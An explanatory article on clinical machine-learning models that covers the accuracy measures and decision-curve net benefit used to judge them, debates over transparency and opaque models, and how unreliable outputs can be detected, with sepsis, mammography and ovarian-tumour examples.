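# Machine learning in clinical care: how accurate it must be, how transparent it must be, and how to detect unreliable outputs

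## Clinical models and the three questions

Hospitals and clinics use machine learning, software that learns patterns from past cases, to predict illness, read images and advise on diagnosis and treatment. A clinical model is any such system whose output bears on a patient's diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. Hospitals also run older decision-support software, which behaves predictably because it applies fixed rules that people wrote, for instance to warn of an unsafe prescription. A clinical model's behaviour depends on the cases it learned from, and often nobody can say why it gave a particular answer. Three questions therefore remain unsettled: how accurate a model must be before clinicians use it on patients, how much people must know about how it works, and how to tell when a particular output is unreliable.

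### Three sorts of model

Risk scores estimate from a patient's health record how likely some event is. They are often built to predict sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast heart rate, also occur in many other conditions. Each hour without treatment can cut survival by 8%, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared that system, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, on April 30, 2026. The FDA (2026) clearance file lists 115 inputs from the record, including laboratory results, vital signs, medications and the patient's complaint on arrival. The software makes a new prediction within an hour of new data arriving. If the risk is high enough, clinicians see a "Sepsis Risk High" flag and a summary of factors that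 may have contributed to it.

Image-reading models look for disease in scans, photographs or microscope slides. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious spots for them, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening*. On November 23, 2026, England began a larger trial, EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

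Language models answer questions in ordinary prose. OpenEvidence, which clinicians use to look up medical evidence, has the best usage figures of those in medicine. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports on an October 2026 study of 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the clinicians sent 270 million queries in that time. About half the queries concerned clinical decisions, often outside the clinician's own specialty. The researchers did not study patient outcomes. More than 40 million Americans a day also ask ChatGPT health questions, by OpenAI's own count in Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare*.

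Language models are the hardest of these to score because their answers can be partly right. A paragraph of advice can name the right drug but give the wrong dose and fail to mention an allergy, whereas a sepsis flag or a cancer finding is either right or wrong once the diagnosis is known.

### From record to treatment

COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego, is a convenient case for following one output from start to finish because its builders published what happened at each stage. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the first five months after the model went live in two emergency departments there in late 2022.

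The software imports data from the health record in real time, and errors can enter at that point through a mistyped value or a test that nobody ordered. Makers can measure how much such errors affect performance. According to the FDA file for the Bayesian Health device, testers did this by altering some inputs and removing others.

Before COMPOSER gives a risk of sepsis, it checks whether the patient's data resemble its training cases, and returns "indeterminate" if they do not. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, designed this check to catch wrong or missing data and unfamiliar kinds of patient. The check does not protect against a model that learned the wrong thing. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) gives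 examples of this failure, including a skin-lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often with cancers in its training photographs. A new photograph with a ruler resembles those photographs, so such a check is unlikely to flag it. Tests on photographs from other clinics are more likely to expose the flaw.

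The alert then has to reach someone who will act on it. In San Diego it went to nurses, who open patients' charts more often than physicians do. An emergency physician there may have 15 to 20 patients at once and would see an alert only if that patient's chart was open. Nurses received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and closed 5.9% of them without giving a response.

For most alerts the nurse chose a response from a list, and over half the time chose "Will Notify MD Immediately". The other choices included "No Infection Suspected", so a nurse can stop a true alarm as well as a false one. The opposite mistake comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong.

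The physician comes last and can examine the patient and order tests before prescribing antibiotics. Boussina and colleagues estimated that an 80-year-old man with sepsis and typical scores would wait 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse notified a physician, and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. Some of that difference may reflect how ill the patients looked, although the estimate adjusts for age, other illnesses and organ function. The team did not measure what happened to flagged patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so there are no data on the harm from false alarms, such as needless antibiotics.

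A language model's answer goes through fewer checks. A clinician who types a question supplies the data and is the only person who reviews the output, and a patient at home may act on the answer without a clinician reviewing it.

### The basic measures

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the model leaves unflagged. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill:

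| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged people are ill. This share, 8.3%, is the positive predictive value. It is low because healthy people outnumber ill ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces more false flags than there are ill people. If 10% of the people were ill, the same model would have a positive predictive value of 50%.

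Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor guide here. The model scores 90%, but a rule that calls everyone healthy scores 99% without identifying anyone who is sick.

The same arithmetic applies to real systems. In the study behind the Bayesian Health clearance, about 3% of 7,732 hospital encounters involved sepsis. The device flagged 185 of the 233 septic encounters within 24 hours of onset (79.4%) and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. It raised 1,895 flags in total, of which 11.7%, or about one in nine, were correct. That figure slightly understates the flags' accuracy, because the FDA file counts a flag on a septic patient as false if it came outside the 24-hour window.

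A model's sensitivity and specificity depend on the cutoff, the score above which it flags a patient. A lower cutoff catches more ill people but also flags more healthy ones. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes performance across all cutoffs. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model with a high AUC can still have mediocre sensitivity or specificity at the cutoff in use. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Prediction and Management of Stroke Rehabilitation* cites a model that predicts which stroke patients will walk independently when they leave hospital. Its AUC was 0.917 and its sensitivity 95.7%, but its specificity was 62.5%, so it wrongly predicted independent walking for more than a third of the patients who did not achieve it.

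Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives many patients a 73% risk of sepsis, about 73 in every 100 of them should develop it. AUC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would make the predicted risks too low but leave the AUC unchanged. Miscalibration matters whenever clinicians treat above a certain level of risk, and it affects net benefit, a measure that weighs true alarms against false ones.

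All these figures describe a model's performance on particular patients. Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or data a model was built on and those it is now used on; when the difference builds up over time, it is called drift. Kelly and colleagues cite a chest X-ray model whose specificity, at one fixed cutoff, ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five sets of images. In the 10,000-person example, a specificity of 0.566 would mean about 4,300 false alarms instead of 990. Even a difference in equipment can cause a shift. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes an eye-scan model that worked well on images from one make of scanner but not on those from another.

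### How the three questions depend on each other

Both of those 2019 papers raised all three questions when few models had reached patients. The questions have changed little since, though models now affect the care of far more patients. Kelly and colleagues complained that researchers reported AUC where clinicians needed predictive values and evidence of benefit. Challen and colleagues worried that errors in opaque models are hard to see, and recommended that a model give no prediction when its confidence is low. *Survival prediction of glioblastoma patients*, a review of models for a brain cancer, asked how far clinicians should rely on such software and how they could catch its inevitable mistakes.

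How accurate a model must be depends on whether anyone can spot its bad outputs. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and 80 of those errors are among the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest. If a person takes over those 200 cases, the model makes 20 errors in the remaining 800. A hospital might accept that 97.5% accuracy but not the original 90%. Accuracy improves because the errors are concentrated in the low-confidence cases. Passing on 200 cases at random would leave about 80 errors in 800, so the model would still be about 90% accurate. The person who takes over the 200 difficult cases also has to get them right.

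A model can be fairly accurate yet produce uncertainty scores that don't help detect its errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* tested two models from one system. One was accurate and could identify a meaningful share of its own errors. The other graded tumours with 74% accuracy, but its uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The test used 1,000 image slices from a single dataset, so the numbers may not carry over to patients, but it is enough to show that accuracy and error detection need to be measured separately.

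"Unreliable" also has to mean something narrower than "wrong". In the 10,000-person example, 990 flags are false even though the model is working as specified, and a clinician who knows the positive predictive value can allow for these errors. An output is more dangerous when it is much more likely to be wrong than the published figures suggest, because the data were faulty or the patient was unlike those in the tests.

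Transparency matters here mostly as a way to catch unreliable outputs. Suppose a model flags a patient with normal vital signs and no sign of infection. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, argues that whether to act depends on why the model raised the flag, because it may have picked up an early trend or a quirk of its training data. UK clinicians describe the same difficulty in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. A laboratory scientist recalled software that flagged red blood cells as a possible sign of a rare anaemia and gave no reason. Staff investigated by hand and were left unsure how far to trust the software. The story shows that clinicians want an explanation of why a model gave a particular output, but not that having one would help them catch more errors.

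Some philosophers would judge clinical models mainly by their accuracy. *Putting explainable AI in context* discusses London, who argues that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands, and that careful testing protects patients better than a demand for explanations. Critics reply that models learn correlations rather than causes. London's position is most persuasive when a model is tested on patients similar to those it will be used for. When the patients differ, past accuracy is a weaker guide to the next output, and the case for explanations or warning signals is stronger.

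### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions. The table above holds for any test with those error rates, but a hospital cannot use it to find its own error rates.

Tests on stored cases provide such numbers for many patients at low cost. They measure how well outputs match known diagnoses, but not what clinicians would have done with those outputs. Their results are also only as general as their data, and Kelly and colleagues cite a review in which only 6% of 516 studies of image-reading models used data from an outside institution. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* gives clinics a checklist that goes well beyond a high AUC: outside testing on similar patients, calibration in the local setting, results at the cutoffs clinicians would use, and a trial in practice.

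Experiments with clinicians can isolate the effect of advice, including advice the researchers know is wrong. But the participants usually know that no patient is at risk, and they may behave differently on a busy ward.

Randomised trials in care are the best way to find out whether patients benefit. Kelly and colleagues cite one that tested software for interpreting fetal heart traces during labour and found no improvement for mothers or babies. Before-and-after comparisons are easier to run but harder to interpret. In San Diego, 10.3% of sepsis patients died in hospital before COMPOSER was introduced and 9.5% afterwards. Boussina and colleagues report a larger reduction, 1.9 percentage points, because their statistical model predicted that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4%. More than half of the estimated reduction therefore depends on that prediction.

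Records of systems in use can reveal drift and rare failures that a trial is too short or small to detect. But if an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never becomes septic, a correct warning can look like a false alarm in these records.

Over 80% of the US physicians who responded to the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) said they use AI professionally. Surveys record use and opinion, so this figure does not show whether AI helps them.

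Regulators' rules and decisions show what an authority has accepted as good enough. The study plan for the Bayesian Health device required the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to exceed 80%. The lower bound was 74.2%, but the FDA cleared the device based on its overall performance.

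## Decision theory on how accurate a model must be

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, implies that whether a clinical model is good enough to use depends on what clinicians do with its output, how much harm each kind of mistake causes, how common the condition is, and what would happen without the model. A typical accuracy requirement, such as the goal of 80% sensitivity in the Bayesian Health study plan, cannot settle the question because it is a single number, chosen in advance, for one kind of error.

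Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a new test with 10% better specificity than the old one but 5% worse sensitivity. If those are percentage points and 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the new test misses 5 more cases but gives 90 fewer false alarms, so it is better unless one missed case is worse than 18 false alarms. If 500 of the 1,000 have the disease, the new test misses 25 more cases and gives only 50 fewer false alarms, so the old test is better if one missed case is worse than two false alarms.

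A minimum sensitivity, such as 90%, has the same problem. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, find no basis for it in decision theory. The model in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, raises 11 false alarms per true one when 1% of people are ill, and one when 10% are. A clinic willing to accept up to nine false alarms per true one could use the model only in the sicker population. According to the same guidance, published in final form as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), there is also no AUC above which a model counts as useful.

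### From harms and benefits to a threshold

Pauker and Kassirer showed in 1975 how to calculate the level of risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. A patient has some probability p of being ill, and the clinician must decide whether to treat without further tests. Let B be the benefit of needed treatment: how much better off an ill patient is with treatment than without it. Let H be the harm of needless treatment: how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. Treating brings the benefit with probability p and the harm with probability 1 − p, so on average it helps if

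p × B > (1 − p) × H

The two sides are equal when p/(1 − p) = H/B, which gives

p = H / (H + B)

The threshold probability is the risk at which treating and not treating are equally good for the patient. If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. If it is four times the harm, the threshold is 20%, and if the two are equal, it is 50%.

Clinicians often reason this way without the algebra. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which kills quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lump in the lung, where they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. But the formula often gives thresholds that look implausible beside what doctors do. Djulbegovic and colleagues think people have sometimes applied it to the wrong problem. If the "disease" is itself the event that treatment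 should prevent, such as another blood clot, the chance of a clot enters the calculation twice, once as the probability of disease and again in the benefit of treatment. Many clinical models predict such events.

For those cases they derive a simpler rule, which is to treat a patient if the risk of the event exceeds the risk of harm from treatment divided by the share of events that treatment prevents. In an example from Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a drug prevents 10% of heart attacks and gives 1% of the people who take it a serious side effect, about as bad as a heart attack. Under this rule, the threshold is 1% divided by 10%, or 10%. If the drug instead prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. So the accuracy a model needs can change when the treatment does, even if the model and the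 patients stay the same.

Many model outputs lead to another test before any treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Testing becomes worthwhile at the lower threshold, and at the higher one the doctor should treat without waiting for a test.

### Net benefit

A threshold tells a clinician when to act on one patient. To judge a model across many patients, Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced net benefit:

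net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives (ill patients whom the model flags), FP the number of false positives, n the number of patients and p the threshold probability. The term p/(1 − p) equals H/B from the derivation above, so multiplying false positives by it expresses them in the same unit as true positives. At a 10% threshold, the harm of a false positive is one ninth of the benefit of a true positive.

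Take an alert that gives only a yes or a no. Among 1,000 patients, 50 will have the event. The alert flags 200 patients, 35 of them correctly, which leaves 165 false alarms and 15 missed cases. At a 10% threshold its net benefit is 0.035 − 0.165 × 1/9, or about +0.017. That is as good as finding 17 cases per 1,000 patients with no false alarms at all. At a 20% threshold each false alarm costs a quarter of a true one, and the result is 0.035 − 0.165 × 1/4, or about −0.006. The ward would then do better without the alert. Flagging no one always scores zero, and flagging everyone is the other obvious alternative:

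| Threshold probability | Flag no one | Use the alert | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | +0.033 | +0.040 |
| 10% | 0 | +0.017 | −0.056 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.006 | −0.188 |

The alert's accuracy is 82% in every row, even though the best choice changes.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives a quick way to find the thresholds at which an alert is useful. An alert is better than flagging no one if its positive predictive value, here 35/200 or 17.5%, is above the threshold. It is better than flagging everyone if the event rate among unflagged patients, here 15/800 or 1.9%, is below the threshold. The alert is therefore the best of the three options for thresholds between 1.9% and 17.5%. By the same rule, the Bayesian Health flags, of which 11.7% were correct, are better than flagging no one if the benefit of a true alarm is at least 7.5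 times the harm of a false one. That is easy to believe if a flag sends a nurse to the bedside, but harder to believe if it starts a toxic drug.

A model that outputs probabilities flags fewer patients as the threshold rises, so researchers plot its net benefit at each threshold as a decision curve. Vickers and colleagues did this for a statistical model in 740 men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer. At thresholds above about 10%, using the model was better than giving every man a biopsy, and at thresholds up to about 90%, it was better than giving none of them one. They guessed that most men's thresholds lay between 10% and 40%, so the model would help nearly all of them.

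Van Calster and colleagues apply the method to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Of 894 women in their data, 434 had cancer. At the usual 10% threshold, ADNEX classified 578 women as high risk, 414 of them correctly. Its net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving everyone extensive surgery. This small difference is equivalent to sparing 116 women, or 13 in every 100, needless extensive surgery without missing any cancer. ADNEX correctly classified 296 women without cancer as low risk but missed 20 cancers, which weigh as much as 180 needless extensive operations at this threshold, and subtracting 180 from 296 gives the net gain of 116.

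The same data show how plain accuracy can mislead. There were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted, but when Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, accuracy at the 10% threshold got markedly worse. More women crossed the threshold, so the model caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms, and accuracy counts a false alarm as heavily as a missed cancer. The guidance advises against 15 of the 32 measures it reviews, including accuracy. It recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit or a similar measure of clinical value, and a plot of predicted risks in people with and without the condition.

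### What to compare the model with

A positive net benefit shows only that using the model is better than flagging no one. The guide *From Algorithm to Bedside* advises clinicians to ask what the model was compared with: "Standard of care, an older score, or nothing at all." The table below compares the alert from the last example with some invented alternatives at a 10% threshold.

| Who or what picks the patients | Flagged | Correctly | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
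|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average clinician | 100 | 22 | 13.3 |
| The alert | 200 | 35 | 16.7 |
| A simple score | 180 | 34 | 17.8 |
| Best clinician | 100 | 30 | 22.2 |

The alert beats the average clinician, but a hospital that can calculate a simple score for free has no reason to buy it. The best clinician beats both but cannot see every patient. Current practice may also be worse than the figures in the average clinician's row. If clinicians reach only half the patients in time, their net benefit drops to about 6.7, which makes the alert much better by comparison.

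*Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) tested a model that looks for a common heart-valve defect. The model did better than treating everyone as affected only at thresholds above about 23%, because the defect was so common among the patients in the study. In a general clinic, where few people have the defect, treating everyone as affected would be a much weaker alternative. Vickers and colleagues' guide cites a prostate cancer model that did worse than performing a biopsy on every man at elevated risk, because the model underestimated the risk of cancer.

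For IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease, the trial's designers set goals of more than 75% sensitivity and 77.5% specificity. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) note in *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* that the designers compared these goals with reports of 33% to 73% sensitivity among board-certified ophthalmologists. The sensitivity goal looks demanding by that comparison, but software that only just met it would still miss about a quarter of cases. A patient who would otherwise get no eye examination might benefit from software with sensitivity well below 75%, provided enough of its referrals were correct.

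A model can be worth using even if it is no more accurate than clinicians. BoneXpert estimates bone age, and its testers measured both how closely it matched radiologists and how much time it saved them. Trials of such tools often set a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse the new method may do and still pass.

If a clinician will see the output, Seneviratne, Shah and Chu recommend comparing clinicians working with the model to clinicians working without it, in *Bridging the implementation gap of machine learning in healthcare*. A newer dispute is whether to leave the clinician out. Robert Wachter expects doctors aided by AI to provide the best care, with AI alone as medicine's "economy class". Ezekiel Emanuel, Vinod Khosla and two co-authors disagree in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a JAMA essay of August 2026. According to Medical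 Economics, they argue that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it is also better than the two together, and that doctors who correct its errors are likely to make results worse. Khosla runs a venture capital firm, so he is not a neutral judge. If they are right, a model that improves doctors' decisions could still be the wrong choice, because the model alone would do better.

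### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Many people would not use a model in clinical care merely because it performs as well as a clinician. One reason is that a model's blind spot affects patients everywhere the model runs, not just one clinician's patients. McCradden and colleagues worry in particular about models that accurately reproduce existing disparities in care and so entrench them.

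Replacing many clinicians with one model that has the same error rate does not change the number of errors per patient, but it makes the errors overlap. If two clinicians each miss 10% of cancers and their errors are independent, only 1% of cancers will be missed by both, so a second opinion catches most of what the first missed. Two hospitals that run the same model will miss the same 10%, so a second opinion from the other hospital catches none of them. This seems a good reason to demand more accuracy from a model that replaces independent readers, and a weaker reason where a person still checks every case. An advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can fix them at every site.

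Another worry is that medical AI makes responsibility "more dispersed", as *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* concludes. A clinician may be liable both for following wrong advice and for rejecting right advice, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026. The review cites a report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* describes judges' long reluctance to treat population statistics as proof of what injured one person, so a model's good average record may not help the courts much. Greater accuracy would mean fewer injuries, but it would not make anyone clearly answerable for those that remained, so clear rules on liability are a more direct remedy.

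*Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* objects that medicine treats individuals, and that even 90% accuracy means systematic harm to a nontrivial number of them. This is a weak argument for holding models to a special standard, because a doctor who is right 90% of the time harms as many people. The paper also counts every wrong answer as a harm, though some lead only to a repeated blood test.

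The main reply to all these arguments is that waiting also harms patients. Suppose a hospital sees 20,000 patients a year like those in the worked example and has no other way to find the cases. At a 10% threshold, it forgoes the equivalent of 333 correct alarms each year it waits for a better alert. Advocates quoted in Axios' *Future of Health Care* go further and call continued reliance on a system that cannot meet demand "the greatest risk in healthcare". *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* points out that a doctor who fails to use a high-performing model might one day breach the duty of care. The American Medical Association's chief executive, John Whyte, is not persuaded by the case for removing doctors. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," he told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

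This dispute is partly about how much better a model should be and partly about how sure people should be that it is better. Under classical decision theory, the best choice is the option with the highest expected benefit, however small or statistically uncertain its lead. The 2019 guide accepts this and gives confidence intervals a minor role. Hoessly advises researchers to show the uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues themselves acknowledged in 2008 that clinicians may want more certainty before a model replaces a well-accepted practice, for instance when it would withhold a treatment that everyone now gets. A defensible form of the higher standard would therefore give the model the same accuracy target as a clinician but require stronger evidence that it meets that target.

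### Who sets the harm ratio

Everything above takes the threshold as given, and Hoessly warns that net benefit is arbitrary unless the threshold reflects real harms and benefits. Clinicians from several countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds ranging from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. At 5% a surgeon accepts 19 needless extensive operations to treat one cancer properly, and at 40% only 1.5, nearly a 13-fold difference. For tuberculous meningitis, a brain infection, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus even on how to work out a threshold.

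Disagreement about the right threshold sometimes doesn't affect whether to use a model. ADNEX did better than operating extensively on everyone or on no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so people with very different values could all support using it. If the best option changes within the range, the 2019 guide would normally call the model's benefit unproven. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) suggests averaging a model's performance over only the relevant thresholds, say 5% to 20%. This gives a single score, but the average can be good even if the model performs poorly for patients at one end of the range.

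Patients can reasonably choose different risk thresholds for the same procedure. In the 2019 guide, a man with school-age children wants any lethal prostate cancer found early, while another man dislikes invasive procedures and will accept a biopsy only at a higher risk. The harm ratio also depends on how the outcome is defined. The guide treats thresholds above 20% as unreasonable for prostate biopsy, although the 2008 paper suggested a range up to 40%. The guide's limit is probably lower because it concerns only high-grade cancer, which is worse to miss, whereas the 2008 figure concerned any cancer.

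Whoever sets the cutoff for a yes/no alert decides how to weigh false alarms against missed cases for every patient, and the alert hides that judgment. *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls such built-in thresholds ethically problematic. A model could instead show the probability and let the patient and clinician choose the threshold. This takes time, and it works only if the probability is well calibrated.

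The weighing is harder to find in language models, because there may be no explicit cutoff. In a test described in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended treatment for a short boy with low growth hormone when prompted to act as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientific rationale for refusing it when prompted to act as an insurer's representative. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a proposal to test models on such cases and publish whose choices they tend to match, since a model could agree with most insurers and disagree with most patients.

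### What net benefit leaves out

The basic formula leaves out the burden of running the model. To include it, Vickers and Elkin ask how many patients a clinician would put through a perfect test to find one case, then subtract one divided by that number from the net benefit. In the worked example at a 10% threshold, the alert has a net benefit of 0.017. A clinician who would test 100 patients subtracts 0.01, so the net benefit stays positive. For one who would test only 50, the subtraction is 0.02 and the result is negative. Limited staff time also reduces the net benefit. If nurses can answer only half the alerts and have no way to pick the best ones, the net benefit halves.

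An overall figure can also hide harm to one group of patients. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients belong to a minority in which the alert flags 80 people, 4 of them correctly. Among the other 800, it flags 120, 31 of them correctly. At a 10% threshold, the alert gains the equivalent of 21 true alarms in the majority and loses more than 4 in the minority. The net gain is still about 17, so the alert looks beneficial overall. Van Calster and colleagues suggest checking calibration separately in such groups. McCradden and colleagues add that matching current practice is a poor goal for patients whom it already fails.

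They also argue that a model should be judged together with the staff and procedures around it. Sepsis Watch, another sepsis model, depended heavily on nurses who urged care teams to respond to its outputs. Without those nurses, it could have performed just as well statistically but helped patients much less.

A model can have good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show. For example, a model might predict which patients will die despite treatment. If doctors then stop treating those patients, more of them die and the predictions appear to come true.

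The most important assumption behind the threshold is that acting on a correct alarm helps. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* describes a trial in women treated for ovarian cancer, in which doctors gave chemotherapy sooner if a blood marker, CA-125, began to rise. The marker revealed relapses earlier, but the women did not live longer. A decision curve based on the assumption that earlier treatment helps would have favoured the test.

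## Arguments about how much of a model must be understood

A hospital can calculate the net benefit of a model that nobody understands, because net benefit depends on which patients the model flags and what happens to them. People disagree about whether good results are enough, and both sides use "transparency" to mean several different things.

### Four kinds of transparency

Disclosure means publishing facts about a model, such as its intended use, training data, validation and known limits. It mainly helps hospital buyers and regulators, who must judge a model before anyone uses it. *Beyond the algorithm*, a review of ethics in radiology and cancer care, cites Fehr and colleagues, who concluded that opaque models remain hard to trust or audit unless regulators enforce public disclosure. Disclosure does little to help a radiologist with a single puzzling scan, beyond showing whether the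 makers tested the model on similar patients.

After an injury, courts and hospital investigators need a record of what the model did, including the software version, the inputs, the output and the clinician's response. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* recommends such logs because an error may come from the model's design, the local installation, a shift in the data or the clinician. A log can show that someone mistyped a laboratory value, even if nobody can explain how that value affected the output.

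An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* gives linear regression and simple decision trees as examples. Developers and regulators can look for faults in such a model before it reaches patients. Clinicians can see which factors it leaves out, so a doctor who knows that a risk score omits recent chemotherapy can allow for that.

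An explanation is an account, for the clinician or patient, of why a model gave a particular output. If the model is opaque, separate software usually produces the explanation afterwards. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that physicians may benefit most from contrastive explanations, which identify what would have changed the output. For example, a sepsis flag might come with the explanation that it would disappear if the patient's heart rate were 90 instead of 120.

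How to make a model easier to understand depends on why people can't understand it. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) borrows a distinction between secrecy, users' lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of machine learning itself. Disclosure can end secrecy and training can improve users' knowledge, but the philosophical dispute is mostly about complexity.

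### Whether good results are enough

Alex John London argued in 2019 for putting accuracy first, starting with examples of ordinary drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance of some offsetting benefit. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes the phrase to use it against him.

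The comparison with drugs supports only some opaque models. Aspirin and lithium have been tested in trials with patients, and London wants models to pass trials against standard care too. Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that the FDA had cleared most AI-based devices by a route that requires equivalence to an existing device and usually no clinical trial. London's argument doesn't cover devices that haven't passed such a trial. The comparison is also limited because a model's performance can change with the make of scanner, whereas a tablet contains the same compound in every hospital.

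Durán and Jongsma give a more general account of when a doctor may believe an opaque model. Under what they call computational reliabilism, a doctor can trust a chemotherapy dose from a program if the program is usually right. Evidence for that comes from four sources:

- checks against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether the results are artefacts of how the model was built
- the track record of earlier systems
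- the judgment of experts

They doubt that explanation software can replace this evidence. If a second program describes the first, doctors need a reason to trust the second, which may be just as opaque. Developers could test the second program, but then doctors' trust would again come from testing.

The weak point in this argument is the word "usually", because a doctor needs to know whether the program is reliable for a particular patient, and an overall track record doesn't show that. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer-treatment adviser, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. They also accept that some insight into a model's workings could be a further sign of reliability.

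They also deny that a reliable prediction determines what a doctor should do. If a model predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms to avoid side effects, and both would say they were putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action, and still see reasons for fear. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, answer that reliability is necessary for trust but not sufficient. But the two doctors would disagree just as much over a model they fully understood, because they differ on how probable sepsis must be before they treat it. The gap therefore supports keeping clinical judgment much more strongly than it supports demanding transparency.

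### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted factors.

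A less accurate program, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to keep them out of hospital would have denied them that treatment.

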